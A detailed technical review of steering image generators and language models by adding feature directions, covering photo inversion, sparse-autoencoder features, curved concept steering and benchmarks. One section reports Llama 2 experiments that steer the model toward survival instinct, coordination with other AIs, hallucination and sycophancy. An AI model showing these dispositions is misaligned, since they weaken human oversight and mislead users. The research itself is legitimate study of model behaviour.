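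According to *ResetEdit* (2026), classifier-free guidance worsens the mismatch between the copy and the photo. Null-text inversion reduces the mismatch by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt until the copy matches, which takes a lot of computation for each photo. *DIA* (2025) explains that negative-prompt inversion instead replaces the empty prompt with the photo's own caption. The runs with and without the prompt then agree during reconstruction, so guidance has no difference to amplify. Direct Inversion records how far the copy drifts from the photo's path at each step and corrects for it. EDICT reconstructs the photo exactly but doubles the computation.

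An exact copy doesn't guarantee a good edit. Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026), in *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, found that exactly reversible methods often became unstable when the edit was large, and picture quality dropped sharply. The methods that preserved the background best followed the new prompt less well. Barancikova and her colleagues recommend a method that is only nearly reversible. *SSI-DM* (2026) makes a similar compromise by adding some noise to the photo before inverting it. Too little noise leaves visible artifacts in the copies, while too much produces copies that look realistic but resemble the photo less.

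### Forcing text features on a photo

Xu and colleagues make all their masked edits on pictures that the model generated. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoder features to real photos, but these are features of the prompt, not of the image activations. Its dictionary of 65,536 features covers the output of T5, a text encoder that several generators use.

The method finds the features for laughing by comparing pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keeping the features whose activation rises most, and combining the results from 100 pairs. It then adds the resulting direction to a single word of the prompt, so in a picture of a woman and a child, either one can be made to laugh by choosing the word "woman" or "kid". The change is weak in the early denoising steps and stronger later, which protects the layout.

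The program first inverts the photo and then denoises with the altered prompt. The weights of the generator and the text encoder stay fixed. In the examples, the edits make people cry, laugh or grow older while preserving their identity and the background. All the measurements come from 432 combinations of generated picture and edit, so they don't include any damage from inversion. Some failures come from the generator's associations with a word. For example, adding a beard turned a woman into a man, and making a dog green gave it a cartoon-like coat.

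This method could attach purple flowers to the word "lawn" but couldn't confine them to the lower left. A masked image feature could in principle confine them there, starting from the same inverted noise.

### Concept Lancet

Choosing the strength is harder with photos because each one already contains a different amount of whatever the user wants to change. In *Concept Lancet*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) estimate that amount first. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they use a dictionary of 5,078 concepts that AI models named in advance, such as "wearing sunglasses" and "made of wood". Each concept's vector is the average embedding of about 30 phrases describing it.

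For each photo, an AI model picks a few dozen relevant concepts at most. The program then rewrites the vector v that guides the generator as a weighted sum of these concepts plus a remainder:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + r

Here d is a concept's vector, w is its weight and r is the remainder, the part the concepts don't cover. As with the L1 penalty described earlier, a penalty on the weights keeps most of them near zero. The edit replaces one concept with another and keeps all the weights and the remainder the same.

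For example, if v is (2, 3, 0.1), "bare" is (1, 0, 0) and "lawn" is (0, 1, 0), then, ignoring the penalty, v is 2 × bare + 3 × lawn, with a remainder of (0, 0, 0.1). If "purple flowers" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), replacing "bare" with "purple flowers" and keeping its weight of 2 gives 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0.1), or (1.2, 3, 1.7).

Adding a concept to a photograph requires replacing another one. To make a bicycle rusty, for example, the AI model proposes replacing "normal". To turn an apple green, the program calculated a strength of 0.586. The apple is visibly green at 0.6, has a brown patch at 0.9 and is badly deformed at 1.5. The edit to a rose needed a strength of 0.695.

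Luo and colleagues tested the method as an addition to existing diffusion editors, using PIE-Bench, a set of source pictures with captions, edit requests and masks. They measured preservation with several scores, including LPIPS outside the mask. For success, they used the CLIP similarity between the request and the masked area. No weights changed. The table gives LPIPS in thousandths:

| Editor | Inversion | Background change | Match to request |
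|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | DDIM | 221 | 21.10 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Direct | 55 | 22.07 |
| P2P-Zero | Direct | 142 | 20.81 |
| P2P-Zero with Concept Lancet | Direct | 68 | 21.13 |
| InfEdit | Virtual | 57 | 22.04 |
| InfEdit with Concept Lancet | Virtual | 53 | 22.45 |

Prompt-to-Prompt carries over the original picture's attention patterns. Its two rows differ only in the inversion method, and the better one reduced the background change by three-quarters. That is a larger reduction than Concept Lancet achieved with either P2P-Zero or InfEdit. Concept Lancet helped P2P-Zero a great deal but InfEdit only slightly. InfEdit uses Virtual Inversion, which holds the reconstruction to the original picture at every step, so it doesn't have to search for the noise that would generate it.

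A larger dictionary also lowered P2P-Zero's LPIPS, from 136 with five concepts per picture to 73 with 30. Presumably a short list forces the program to attribute parts of the picture to the wrong concept. The method can't easily move objects or change their number, so it would be poorly suited to a request for exactly three flowers.

### Typing "add purple flowers"

Instruction-following editors avoid inversion. Their makers train them on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction and the edited picture, so the photo is part of the input. InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, learned from examples that other AI models had produced. The weights change during this training, but not for each photo.

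By late 2026 such editors were in everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, counting both new pictures and edits. The closest published example to the lawn is in *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026). Given a photo of a zebra and the instruction "Let's add some flowers in the field", the paper's editor added flowers and left the zebra and the composition unchanged. This is a selected example, and the same editor failed to replace a baseball with an orange.

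For the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, voters chose the better of two edits of the same picture without knowing which model made each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1,181, ahead of Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 at 1,135 and Google's Nano Banana 2 at 1,108. The best version of Flux Kontext, from May 2025, was rated 927. By the usual Elo formula, Sunburst would win about four in five votes against that version of Flux Kontext.

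That gap matters for the user study by Kamenetsky and colleagues, which compared their features with Flux Kontext. Participants preferred the features overall in 70 per cent of comparisons. But the study tested a series of increasingly strong edits, and Flux Kontext has no strength setting, so the researchers had to improvise one. The result is good evidence that the features allow graded control, but weak evidence that they would beat a current editor at a single edit.

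A single vote also covers both whether an edit succeeded and whether everything else was preserved. *MIEScore* (2026) had people rate these separately for 12 editors. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro followed instructions best and were among the most reliable at preserving the original. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) used tasks in which an unwanted change is easy to detect, such as circling a particular dot. Nano Banana Pro produced the required mark in 53.0 per cent of cases, and in 48.7 per cent it also left the rest of the picture intact. InstructPix2Pix produced the mark 322 times but preserved the rest only once. Modern editors have clearly improved at leaving the rest of a picture alone, although *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) warns that an obvious success on one part of a request can hide failures on the others.

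### Placement, strength and cause

Other editing tools now let users control exactly where a change goes too, as forcing features does. OpenAI's editor lets users mark the place, and Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* describes a Google editor that changes a sky or a garment inside an outlined area. A feature's mask is usually coarser than such an outline because it follows the generator's grid.

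Neither approach guarantees that everything outside the mask stays the same. Google acknowledges that a character's appearance may change between the original and edited pictures, and features chosen by D-Scope also altered the surroundings. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask would fix this in both cases, but it would cut off any shadow that the new flowers cast beyond the mask.

The ability to adjust an edit's strength by degrees remains a more useful difference. *UniSlider* (2026) notes that editors such as InstructPix2Pix produce a single edit and offer no way to set its strength. Images 2.6 has a new complexity setting, but Mediasat explains that it controls how much the model plans a scene, so a user who wants slightly more purple has to reword the request.

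Researchers have begun adding sliders to instruction-following editors to vary an edit's strength. SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext need extra training for this, while *FlowSlider* (2026) needs none. *SliderEdit++* (2026) tested existing sliders and found that their effects were often far from continuous. A feature's strength is a number in a sum, so it can vary continuously, but its visible effect may still be uneven. The apple, for example, went from green to deformed over a fairly short range of strengths.

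Forced features have the clearest advantage when the user wants to know what caused a change. After inverting a photo, the user can compare three pictures: the photo, the copy made with nothing forced, and the edited version. Any difference between the photo and the copy comes from inversion. If the noise, prompt and other settings are the same, any difference between the copy and the edited version comes from the forced feature. If a garden fence turns purple only in the edited version, the user can check whether the patches that activate the feature include purple fences.

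Someone who types "add purple flowers" into a commercial photo editor sees only the photo and the result. The editor is also a neural network, so its makers could look for features inside it, but its users can't access its activations.

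## Why a forced feature may not give the requested change

Even with full access to a generator's activations, forcing on a well-matched flower feature, on suitable ground and at a suitable denoising step, can still produce a plain lawn. Increasing the strength helps with only some of the possible causes. It doesn't help if the feature responds to flowers but doesn't cause the generator to draw them, and it can ruin the picture before any flowers appear.

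### Responding to a concept without producing it

Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at what activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately measured how a feature affects a language model's output. They distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly change the words it writes.

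Both measurements start from a list of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the feature's decoder direction should make more likely, judging by the weights of the model's final layer. The input score looks at the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and gives the share of them that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and calculate the following quantity with and without the feature forced on:

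P = (1 − r ÷ V) × p

Here r is the rank of the list's most probable token among all V tokens in the vocabulary, and p is its probability. The output score is how much P rises when the feature is forced on. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and "flower" starts in 400th place with probability 0.0001, so P is 0.00006. If forcing the feature on lifts "flower" to 10th place with probability 0.02, P becomes 0.0198, and the output score is about 0.02.

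One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Forcing it on moderately had no useful effect. Forcing it on strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

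Among 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Discarding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with another team's lower scores. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the gains are 86 and 21 per cent. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature scored below 0.1, so filtering does not help a user who wants one of those concepts.

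The distinction probably also applies to image generators, but less strongly. A language model processes existing text, so features that only recognise things are useful in it. An image generator's activations mostly serve to draw the picture, but the generator also has to process the prompt and its own half-finished picture.

Evidence from image models fits this. Surkov and colleagues' empty-prompt test on SDXL Turbo is close to an output score for pictures, and the composition features did well on it. The features of the middle block, mid.0, were also fairly consistent in what activated them, but forcing them on had less effect.

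Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give more direct evidence from FLUX.1-schnell, a generator that processes the prompt and the picture in two parallel streams for its first 19 blocks. Instead of sparse autoencoders, they trained transcoders, which use the same kind of dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. With these they could graph which earlier features raise or lower a later one. To steer, they multiplied a feature's activation by a number α, so 0 switches the feature off and −30 pushes it strongly in the opposite direction. In their main tests, people labelled the pictures without knowing which features had been changed. The cases came from an exploratory search of about 2,000 features, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

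When given a prompt like "a room without a cat", the generator usually draws the cat, even though the text stream has features for emptiness that respond correctly to "without". When Mazur and colleagues amplified those features, the cat was absent from 12.5 per cent of the pictures, compared with 8.75 per cent when they changed nothing. When they suppressed the features for the cat itself, it was absent from all 80 pictures.

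Another text feature mainly inhibits cat features in the graph, although it is most active on the word "dog" and would be labelled a dog feature from its examples. Suppressing the ordinary dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Suppressing this feature as well turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures. The strengths differed between the two tests, so the added feature may not account for all of the improvement.

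The image stream has a similar problem. Two features in neighbouring layers are both active on reflections in water and mirrors. Among pictures where suppressing a feature made the reflection fade or vanish, the water's surface survived in 38 of 44 for the earlier feature and 18 of 48 for the later one. By an AI model's ratings of the same pictures, far fewer reflections disappeared, but suppressing the earlier feature still did less damage. A user could not tell which feature to pick by looking at the patches that activate them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the same gap between what activates a feature and what it does explains D-Scope's uneven side effects.

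The remedy is to test a feature by forcing it on before relying on it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for a method that takes less work. It measured 300 features in each of four language models and found that screening features beforehand made steering cleaner in new contexts, but the best predictor of clean steering differed from model to model. In the lawn example, a user could take the ten features that best match "flowers", force each one on in a test picture, and keep the one that draws flowers, which would take seconds with a one-step generator.

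### Concepts that follow a curve

Adding a feature's decoder direction moves the activations along a straight line, which works well only if the concept also changes along a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does and proposes a method, KANSteer, for cases where it doesn't.

For each concept, the researchers wrote five prompts that differed only in degree. For curly hair, the levels were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. The generator, FLUX.1-schnell, generated all five images from the same starting noise, and the researchers recorded what one block added to the activations at each position. They chose the last block that processes text and image separately, because removing its contribution removed the attribute from the picture.

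They then drew a line from the first level to the last and measured how far the levels in between lay from it. Their measure is 0 for a level on the line and 1 for a level whose displacement from the start is at right angles to the line. Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7. They conclude that at most 30 per cent of a typical displacement follows the line. If the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name (the residual norm) suggests, this conclusion overstates the bend. A displacement with 0.7 of its length at right angles to the line still has about 0.71 along it, since 0.7² + 0.71² is about 1.

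A toy version with two channels shows why the bend matters. Suppose that straight hair is at (0, 0), wavy hair at (2, 2.5) and coily hair at (4, 0). A fixed direction from straight to coily moves along the bottom edge:

| Point on the line | Distance to straight | Distance to wavy | Distance to coily |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.69 | 3 |
| (1.9, 0) | 1.9 | 2.50 | 2.1 |
| (2.1, 0) | 2.1 | 2.50 | 1.9 |
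| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.69 | 1 |

As a fixed direction moves the activation from straight hair toward coily hair, wavy hair is never the nearest familiar state. If the later layers treat an unfamiliar activation roughly like the nearest familiar one, the hair stays straight until the halfway point and then turns coily. Butt and colleagues saw this pattern when they raised the strength of the fixed direction. Their pictures kept the starting attribute and then jumped to the final one. They didn't trace the jump through the later layers, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

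KANSteer replaces the line with a learned curve. An encoder, e, converts the activations x at one position into a single number that says how far along the concept they are. A second function, γ, converts any such number into a point on the curve. To steer by a strength α, the program calculates

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

In the toy example, the curve γ(z) = (z, 2.5 − 0.625(z − 2)²) passes through all three states. A strength of 2 adds (2, 2.5) to straight hair (z = 0), which makes it wavy. The same strength adds (2, −2.5) to wavy hair (z = 2), which makes it coily. If the curve were a straight line, a strength of 2 would add the same vector both times.

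Both functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which build complicated functions from learned curves of one variable. The function γ has one curve for each of the 3,072 channels. For every pair of levels, training compares the displacement the curve predicts with the real one. Both pictures started from the same noise, so most of what is particular to them cancels out. Training also penalizes the encoder if it puts the levels in the wrong order.

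The researchers first had to discard the 1 per cent of positions with the largest activations. A few of these activations were more than 120 times as large as the median, and they would have accounted for about 99 per cent of the total squared error. Removing the block's contribution at the discarded positions didn't visibly change the pictures.

The comparison covered ten concepts, including age, facial expression, weather and beards, with 600 new starting points per level. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changed in the same direction as the wording, where 1 is a perfect match. FID here compares the steered pictures with pictures generated from prompts for the same levels. The last column gives the share of the real displacement that each method failed to reproduce.

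| Generator | Method | Directional CLIP | FID | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | Line | 0.108 | 47.9 | 62% |
| | Curve | 0.170 | 28.6 | 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | Line | 0.086 | 38.2 | 49% |
| | Curve | 0.149 | 28.3 | 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | Line | 0.053 | 46.7 | 54% |
| | Curve | 0.110 | 33.8 | 48% |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curves only on one-step pictures, so the results for the other two settings test whether the curves transfer. In the one-step setting, the curve had the higher directional CLIP at 38 of the 40 levels after the first. The exceptions were summer and autumn.

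This is good evidence that a curve follows intermediate states better than a line does, but weaker evidence that concepts bend sharply. Even the best curves leave nearly half of the displacement unexplained, and a straight line accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variation in the learned curve for hair, and 86 per cent for facial expression. Some of the bending also comes from the choice of levels. The levels for time of day run from the blue hour through midday to night, and no one would expect the two dark levels to lie at opposite ends of a line.

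The method also needs five levels that the generator can already draw from a prompt, and a user who can prompt for wavy hair has less need to steer towards it. Butt and colleagues partly address this by fitting the curve on the first three levels and steering to all five. The curve still produced curly and coily hair, and its directional CLIP was 0.110, compared with 0.050 for the line. But its FID rose to 61.7, more than twice its value when the curve was fitted on all five levels.

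They didn't test sparse autoencoder features or the colour of a single object. If the shades from white through lilac to purple also follow a curve, a purple feature might leave white flowers white over a range of strengths and then suddenly turn them deep purple. A user who wanted lilac would then do better to look for a lilac feature than to force the purple one on at half strength.

### Too weak and too strong

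Even a feature with the right effect has a limited range of useful strengths. Mazur and colleagues measured this for a pair of features that represent "left" and "right" in the prompt. Their 16 prompts each put a red object on the left, and they tried to move it by amplifying "right" and suppressing "left" by the same amount. They made 80 pictures at each strength:

| Strength | Main result |
|---|---|
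| 3 | 98.8% kept their composition |
| 10 | 85% had the red object on the right |
| 30 | 74% were degraded beyond recognition |
| 100 | 92.5% were degraded beyond recognition |

Tripling a strength that did nothing gave a good edit, and tripling it again ruined most of the pictures.

The useful range also differs from one feature to the next. Suppressing "left" alone moved the object in 39 per cent of pictures at a strength of 10 and in 78 per cent at 30, a strength that ruined most pictures when both features were changed. In another test, the generator normally drew the prompt's "bat" as the animal. Amplifying five features for baseball produced a baseball scene in 33 per cent of pictures at 30 and 70 per cent at 100. The range differs partly because these strengths are multipliers, so multiplying a barely active feature by 30 can change its activation less than multiplying a very active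 one by 10.

A weak push can have no effect because a later unit may not respond until its input passes a threshold. Suppose a unit for drawing petals adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If bare grass contributes −3, a push of 2 brings the sum to −1 and the output stays at zero. A push of 4 brings the sum to 1, and petals begin to appear.

Strong pushes do damage partly because of normalisation. Generators like FLUX.1 rescale the activations at each position to a standard size before most layers use them, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If a push at right angles to the existing activations is ρ times as long as they are, the original content keeps

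1 ÷ √(1 + ρ²)

of its former size after rescaling. With ρ at 0.15, it keeps 99 per cent. With ρ at 1.5, the highest strength in D-Scope's tests, it keeps only 55 per cent. The later layers then have less information about the surroundings to help them draw convincing flowers.

Because the same strength has a different effect for each feature, it makes more sense to compare edits that change the picture by the same amount. Yeung and colleagues try four strengths, each double the last, and estimate what each method would gain at a fixed LPIPS distance from the original picture. For example, if one strength gains 0.02 at a distance of 0.10 and the next gains 0.04 at 0.20, the estimated gain at 0.15 is 0.03. Similarly, a user can decide how much change to the rest of the garden is acceptable, then raise the strength in small steps until the picture reaches that limit.

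### Purple flowers on green grass

"Purple flowers" combines two concepts, and the generator has to apply the colour to the flowers. Generators often get this wrong even with an ordinary prompt. *Color Bind* (2025) found that they reproduce colours much more accurately for a single object than for several objects of different colours, because the colours swap or leak. It also tested five methods for correcting this during generation, and all five made the colours of single objects worse.

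Learned associations seem to cause much of the trouble. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a diffusion model as a classifier, using it to pick which of several descriptions best fits a picture. For fruit in natural colours, its accuracy was 77.6 per cent with one object and 21.2 per cent with two, and it often gave one object the typical colour of the other. With unnatural colours, correct matches outnumbered wrong ones. The model can apparently track which colour belongs to which object, but familiar pairings interfere.

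Forcing features on can cause the same leakage. Mazur and colleagues took 16 prompts with a red object and a blue one, such as an apple and a cup, and amplified text features for red that also fed weakly into the blue object. At a strength of 30, the blue object turned red in 25 per cent of pictures, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5 per cent. Raising the strength to 100 did not make the change more accurate, as the figures shifted only slightly, to 20 and 65 per cent.

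Those features belong to words, so they have no position in the picture. With an image feature, a mask can bind the colour to an object by applying it only at chosen positions. But in D-Scope's tests on SANA-Sprint, each grid position covered a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A small flower might fill a third of such a square, and the feature would push the grass in the rest towards purple too. Layers that mix information between positions can spread the colour further.

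If the dictionary has a single feature for purple flowers, using it would avoid the problem. Otherwise the user could make two edits, first adding the flowers and then forcing on the purple feature inside their outline. It is less certain how well two features work together. D-Scope's benchmark forces on only one at a time, and Arad and colleagues call the interaction of several features an open challenge.

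A small experiment in *DifFRACT* suggests that adding a new colour may require suppressing the old one. For a prompt asking for a red apple, amplifying features for blue had no visible effect. Suppressing the red features mostly gave green apples. Doing both gave a blue apple for three of five starting points. Five images are too few to prove much, but the result is plausible, since a stronger red signal could keep the blue one from having a visible effect. To turn a bed of white flowers purple, it might therefore help to suppress a white feature while forcing on a purple one.

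### Missing and split features

Sometimes no single suitable feature is available. Across the 30 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues used for steering, only 41.3 per cent of the features were active in enough pictures to enter the search index, so a typed phrase can't find the rest. A concept may also have no feature. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) points out, for image classification, that sparse autoencoders learn to reproduce activations and so favour features that help with reconstruction over features that a particular task needs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also warns that a dictionary may be incomplete.

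Exact numbers seem to be missing in FLUX.1. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature that was about five times as active for three apples as for one, but no more active for five apples than for three. It seems to represent "several". The text stream does have features for particular numbers, so they amplified these in prompts that asked for five objects and counted the results:

| Amplified number | Average objects drawn |
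|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Bigger numbers gave more objects, but the average never matched the number. Someone who wanted exactly three purple flowers could use such a feature to get fewer flowers, but would have to count them and try again if the count was wrong.

The opposite problem occurs when the dictionary divides a concept among several features. Sparse training makes this more likely. Suppose that a patch of lavender has a flower component of 5 and a purple component of 5, at right angles to each other. Describing it with separate flower and purple features takes a total score of 5 + 5 = 10. A single lavender feature needs a score of only √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, so an L1 penalty favours it whenever the dictionary has room. A large dictionary may end up with features for lavender, irises and crocuses, each of which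 draws one kind of purple flower, but no feature for purple flowers in general.

Splitting also happens across layers. In FLUX.1, the graph for a watercolour feature led back to five others, including ones for steam and clouds, bright mixed colours, light haze and pastel shades. Changing all five together made a picture of a cat more or less like a watercolour without changing the cat. This is a single example with no measured success rate.

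Mazur and colleagues compared five features that respond to the words "baseball bat" with five that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the first set replaced or removed the bat in 45.8 per cent of pictures. Suppressing the second set usually left a plain wooden stick. The figure for sticks is uncertain, because people counted them in 87.5 per cent of pictures, while an AI rater counted them in 37.5 per cent and often called the same object a bat. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable bat in 2.1 per cent. A search based on activation would find only the first set.

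If one feature isn't enough, the user has to decide which others to add. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in language models, simply taking the features with the highest scores is not the best choice, and that it can help to include features whose directions are similar to that of the concept. Mazur and colleagues compared several rules on an image generator. They used prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX.1 often draws in red. In each test they suppressed one image feature for red, either alone or with three text features. The figures are percentages of 240 pictures:

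| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| With the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

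Suppressing the red feature alone often fails because it is switched back on by text features that link stop signs with red. Suppressing those as well fixes most pictures, but choosing the wrong additional features destroys the object. The graph does only modestly better than the simpler rule above it. The difference in correct colours could be due to chance, and an AI rater found a gap of only 2.5 points in destroyed objects. Each graph also takes about 40 minutes to compute on a fast graphics card.

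The graph's features failed worst at turning a strawberry blue, and destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. Mazur and colleagues think this is because red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the features that link red to strawberries also removes the strawberry.

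## The same operation in language and audio models

A language model writes text one token at a time. Each layer holds a list of activations for every token, much as an image generator's layer holds one for every grid position. Researchers steer the model with the same sum as before, h′ = h + strength × direction. If someone asks for a description of a lawn, adding a flower direction could bring flowers into the text.

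### Directions from pairs of answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed a dense direction from multiple-choice questions. They gave the model each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The direction v is the average difference between the activations at that final letter:

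v = average of (activations with the behaviour − activations with its opposite)

If two pairs of runs give the differences (2, 0) and (1, 2), their average, v, is (1.5, 1). Steering adds a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and corrigibility (accepting changes to itself). The table shows the average probability that the version with 13 billion weights gave to the answer showing the behaviour, with a multiplier of 1. The system prompt is a written instruction to behave that way.

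| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Short-term reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

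Steering alone increased every behaviour except sycophancy, and for five of the seven behaviours it added to the effect of the prompt. The test questions had the same format as those used to produce the directions, which probably helped. In free-form answers, large multipliers made the writing worse. Computing a direction took less than five minutes on one graphics card.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering used a sparse autoencoder feature. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. They turned the feature up and put the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing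 to cross the bridge.

The researchers clamped the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), by Jørgensen and Hansen, uses the same procedure and spells it out. It keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it comes down to

h′ = h + (target − s) × f

where s is the feature's current activation and f its decoder direction. With a target of 10, a token where the feature is at 2 gets 8 × f, and a token where it is at 0 gets 10 × f. As with the door units in a GAN, the control ends up at the same value everywhere.

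The demonstration showed that one feature can change nearly everything a model writes, but that feature was carefully chosen from millions. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's early experiments as qualitative. Researchers turned features up and down and looked at whether the replies changed as expected.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and an AI judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

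score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, scored about 0.9 on average. Sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.2. A difference of means scored somewhat higher than the features but still far below prompting.

This conflicts with Golden Gate Claude less than it seems to, because a feature can have a large effect on a model and still be a poor way to get a useful answer about a given subject. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so the total was 0. Some of Golden Gate Claude's replies might also have scored 0.

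The benchmark also relied on feature labels that an AI model had written, and Wu and colleagues caution that the quality of these labels may have affected the result. If a label is wrong, the test switches on a feature for one concept and checks the output for a different one.

### One feature against a difference of means

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a different task and different methods for choosing and applying features. To choose features without relying on labels, Xie ran the model with and without an instruction or some worked examples, listed the most active features at the last token of each prompt, and removed those that appeared on both lists. Many of the shared features had nothing to do with the task.

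A constant push made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie weakened it with each new token t:

strength at t = α × (1 ÷ (1 + ωt))ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3.2 at the ninth. The push is therefore applied mostly to the first few tokens, and the model generates the rest of the answer with little further steering.

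The main test used maths word problems and two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the correct number anywhere:

| | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Difference of means | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One feature | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| One typed word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
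| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The feature did better in two of these three comparisons and in most of the others, but its results are nearly the same as those from starting the answer with a particular word. The difference of means made the larger model begin with "First", and typing "First" gave 58.2 and 57.4 per cent on the same two tests, again close to the steered result. Much of the comparison therefore seems to have been between opening words, which is weak evidence about which kind of direction is better in general. The feature's best results on GSM8K and SVAMP also came from different values of k.

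The better method depended on the format. For replies in JSON, a structured data format, the difference of means succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time and the best of three features 43.9 per cent. For lower case, the rates were 95.6 and 92.2 per cent. For capitals, the feature succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for the difference of means and 70.1 per cent for a plain instruction. The feature's automatic label described rules in user agreements, so searching the labels for "capital letters" would not have found it.

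For instructions to include or avoid a particular word, the same features were active with and without the instruction, so there was no suitable feature to force on.

### Choosing the features that work

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring but changed how features get their labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with a very low output score, which is Arad and colleagues' measure of a feature's effect on the model's writing. They kept the 50 best matches. They also tried 20 strengths and picked one for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used the same strength for all features.

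On the larger Gemma 2 model, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. These results support the claim that well-chosen features do far better than AxBench suggested. The paper's full title makes a broader claim, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The same two researchers also tested 100 random features with their original labels and got roughly the old, low score, so the improvement came from the new selection and labels (and perhaps the separately tuned strengths) rather than from more lenient scoring.

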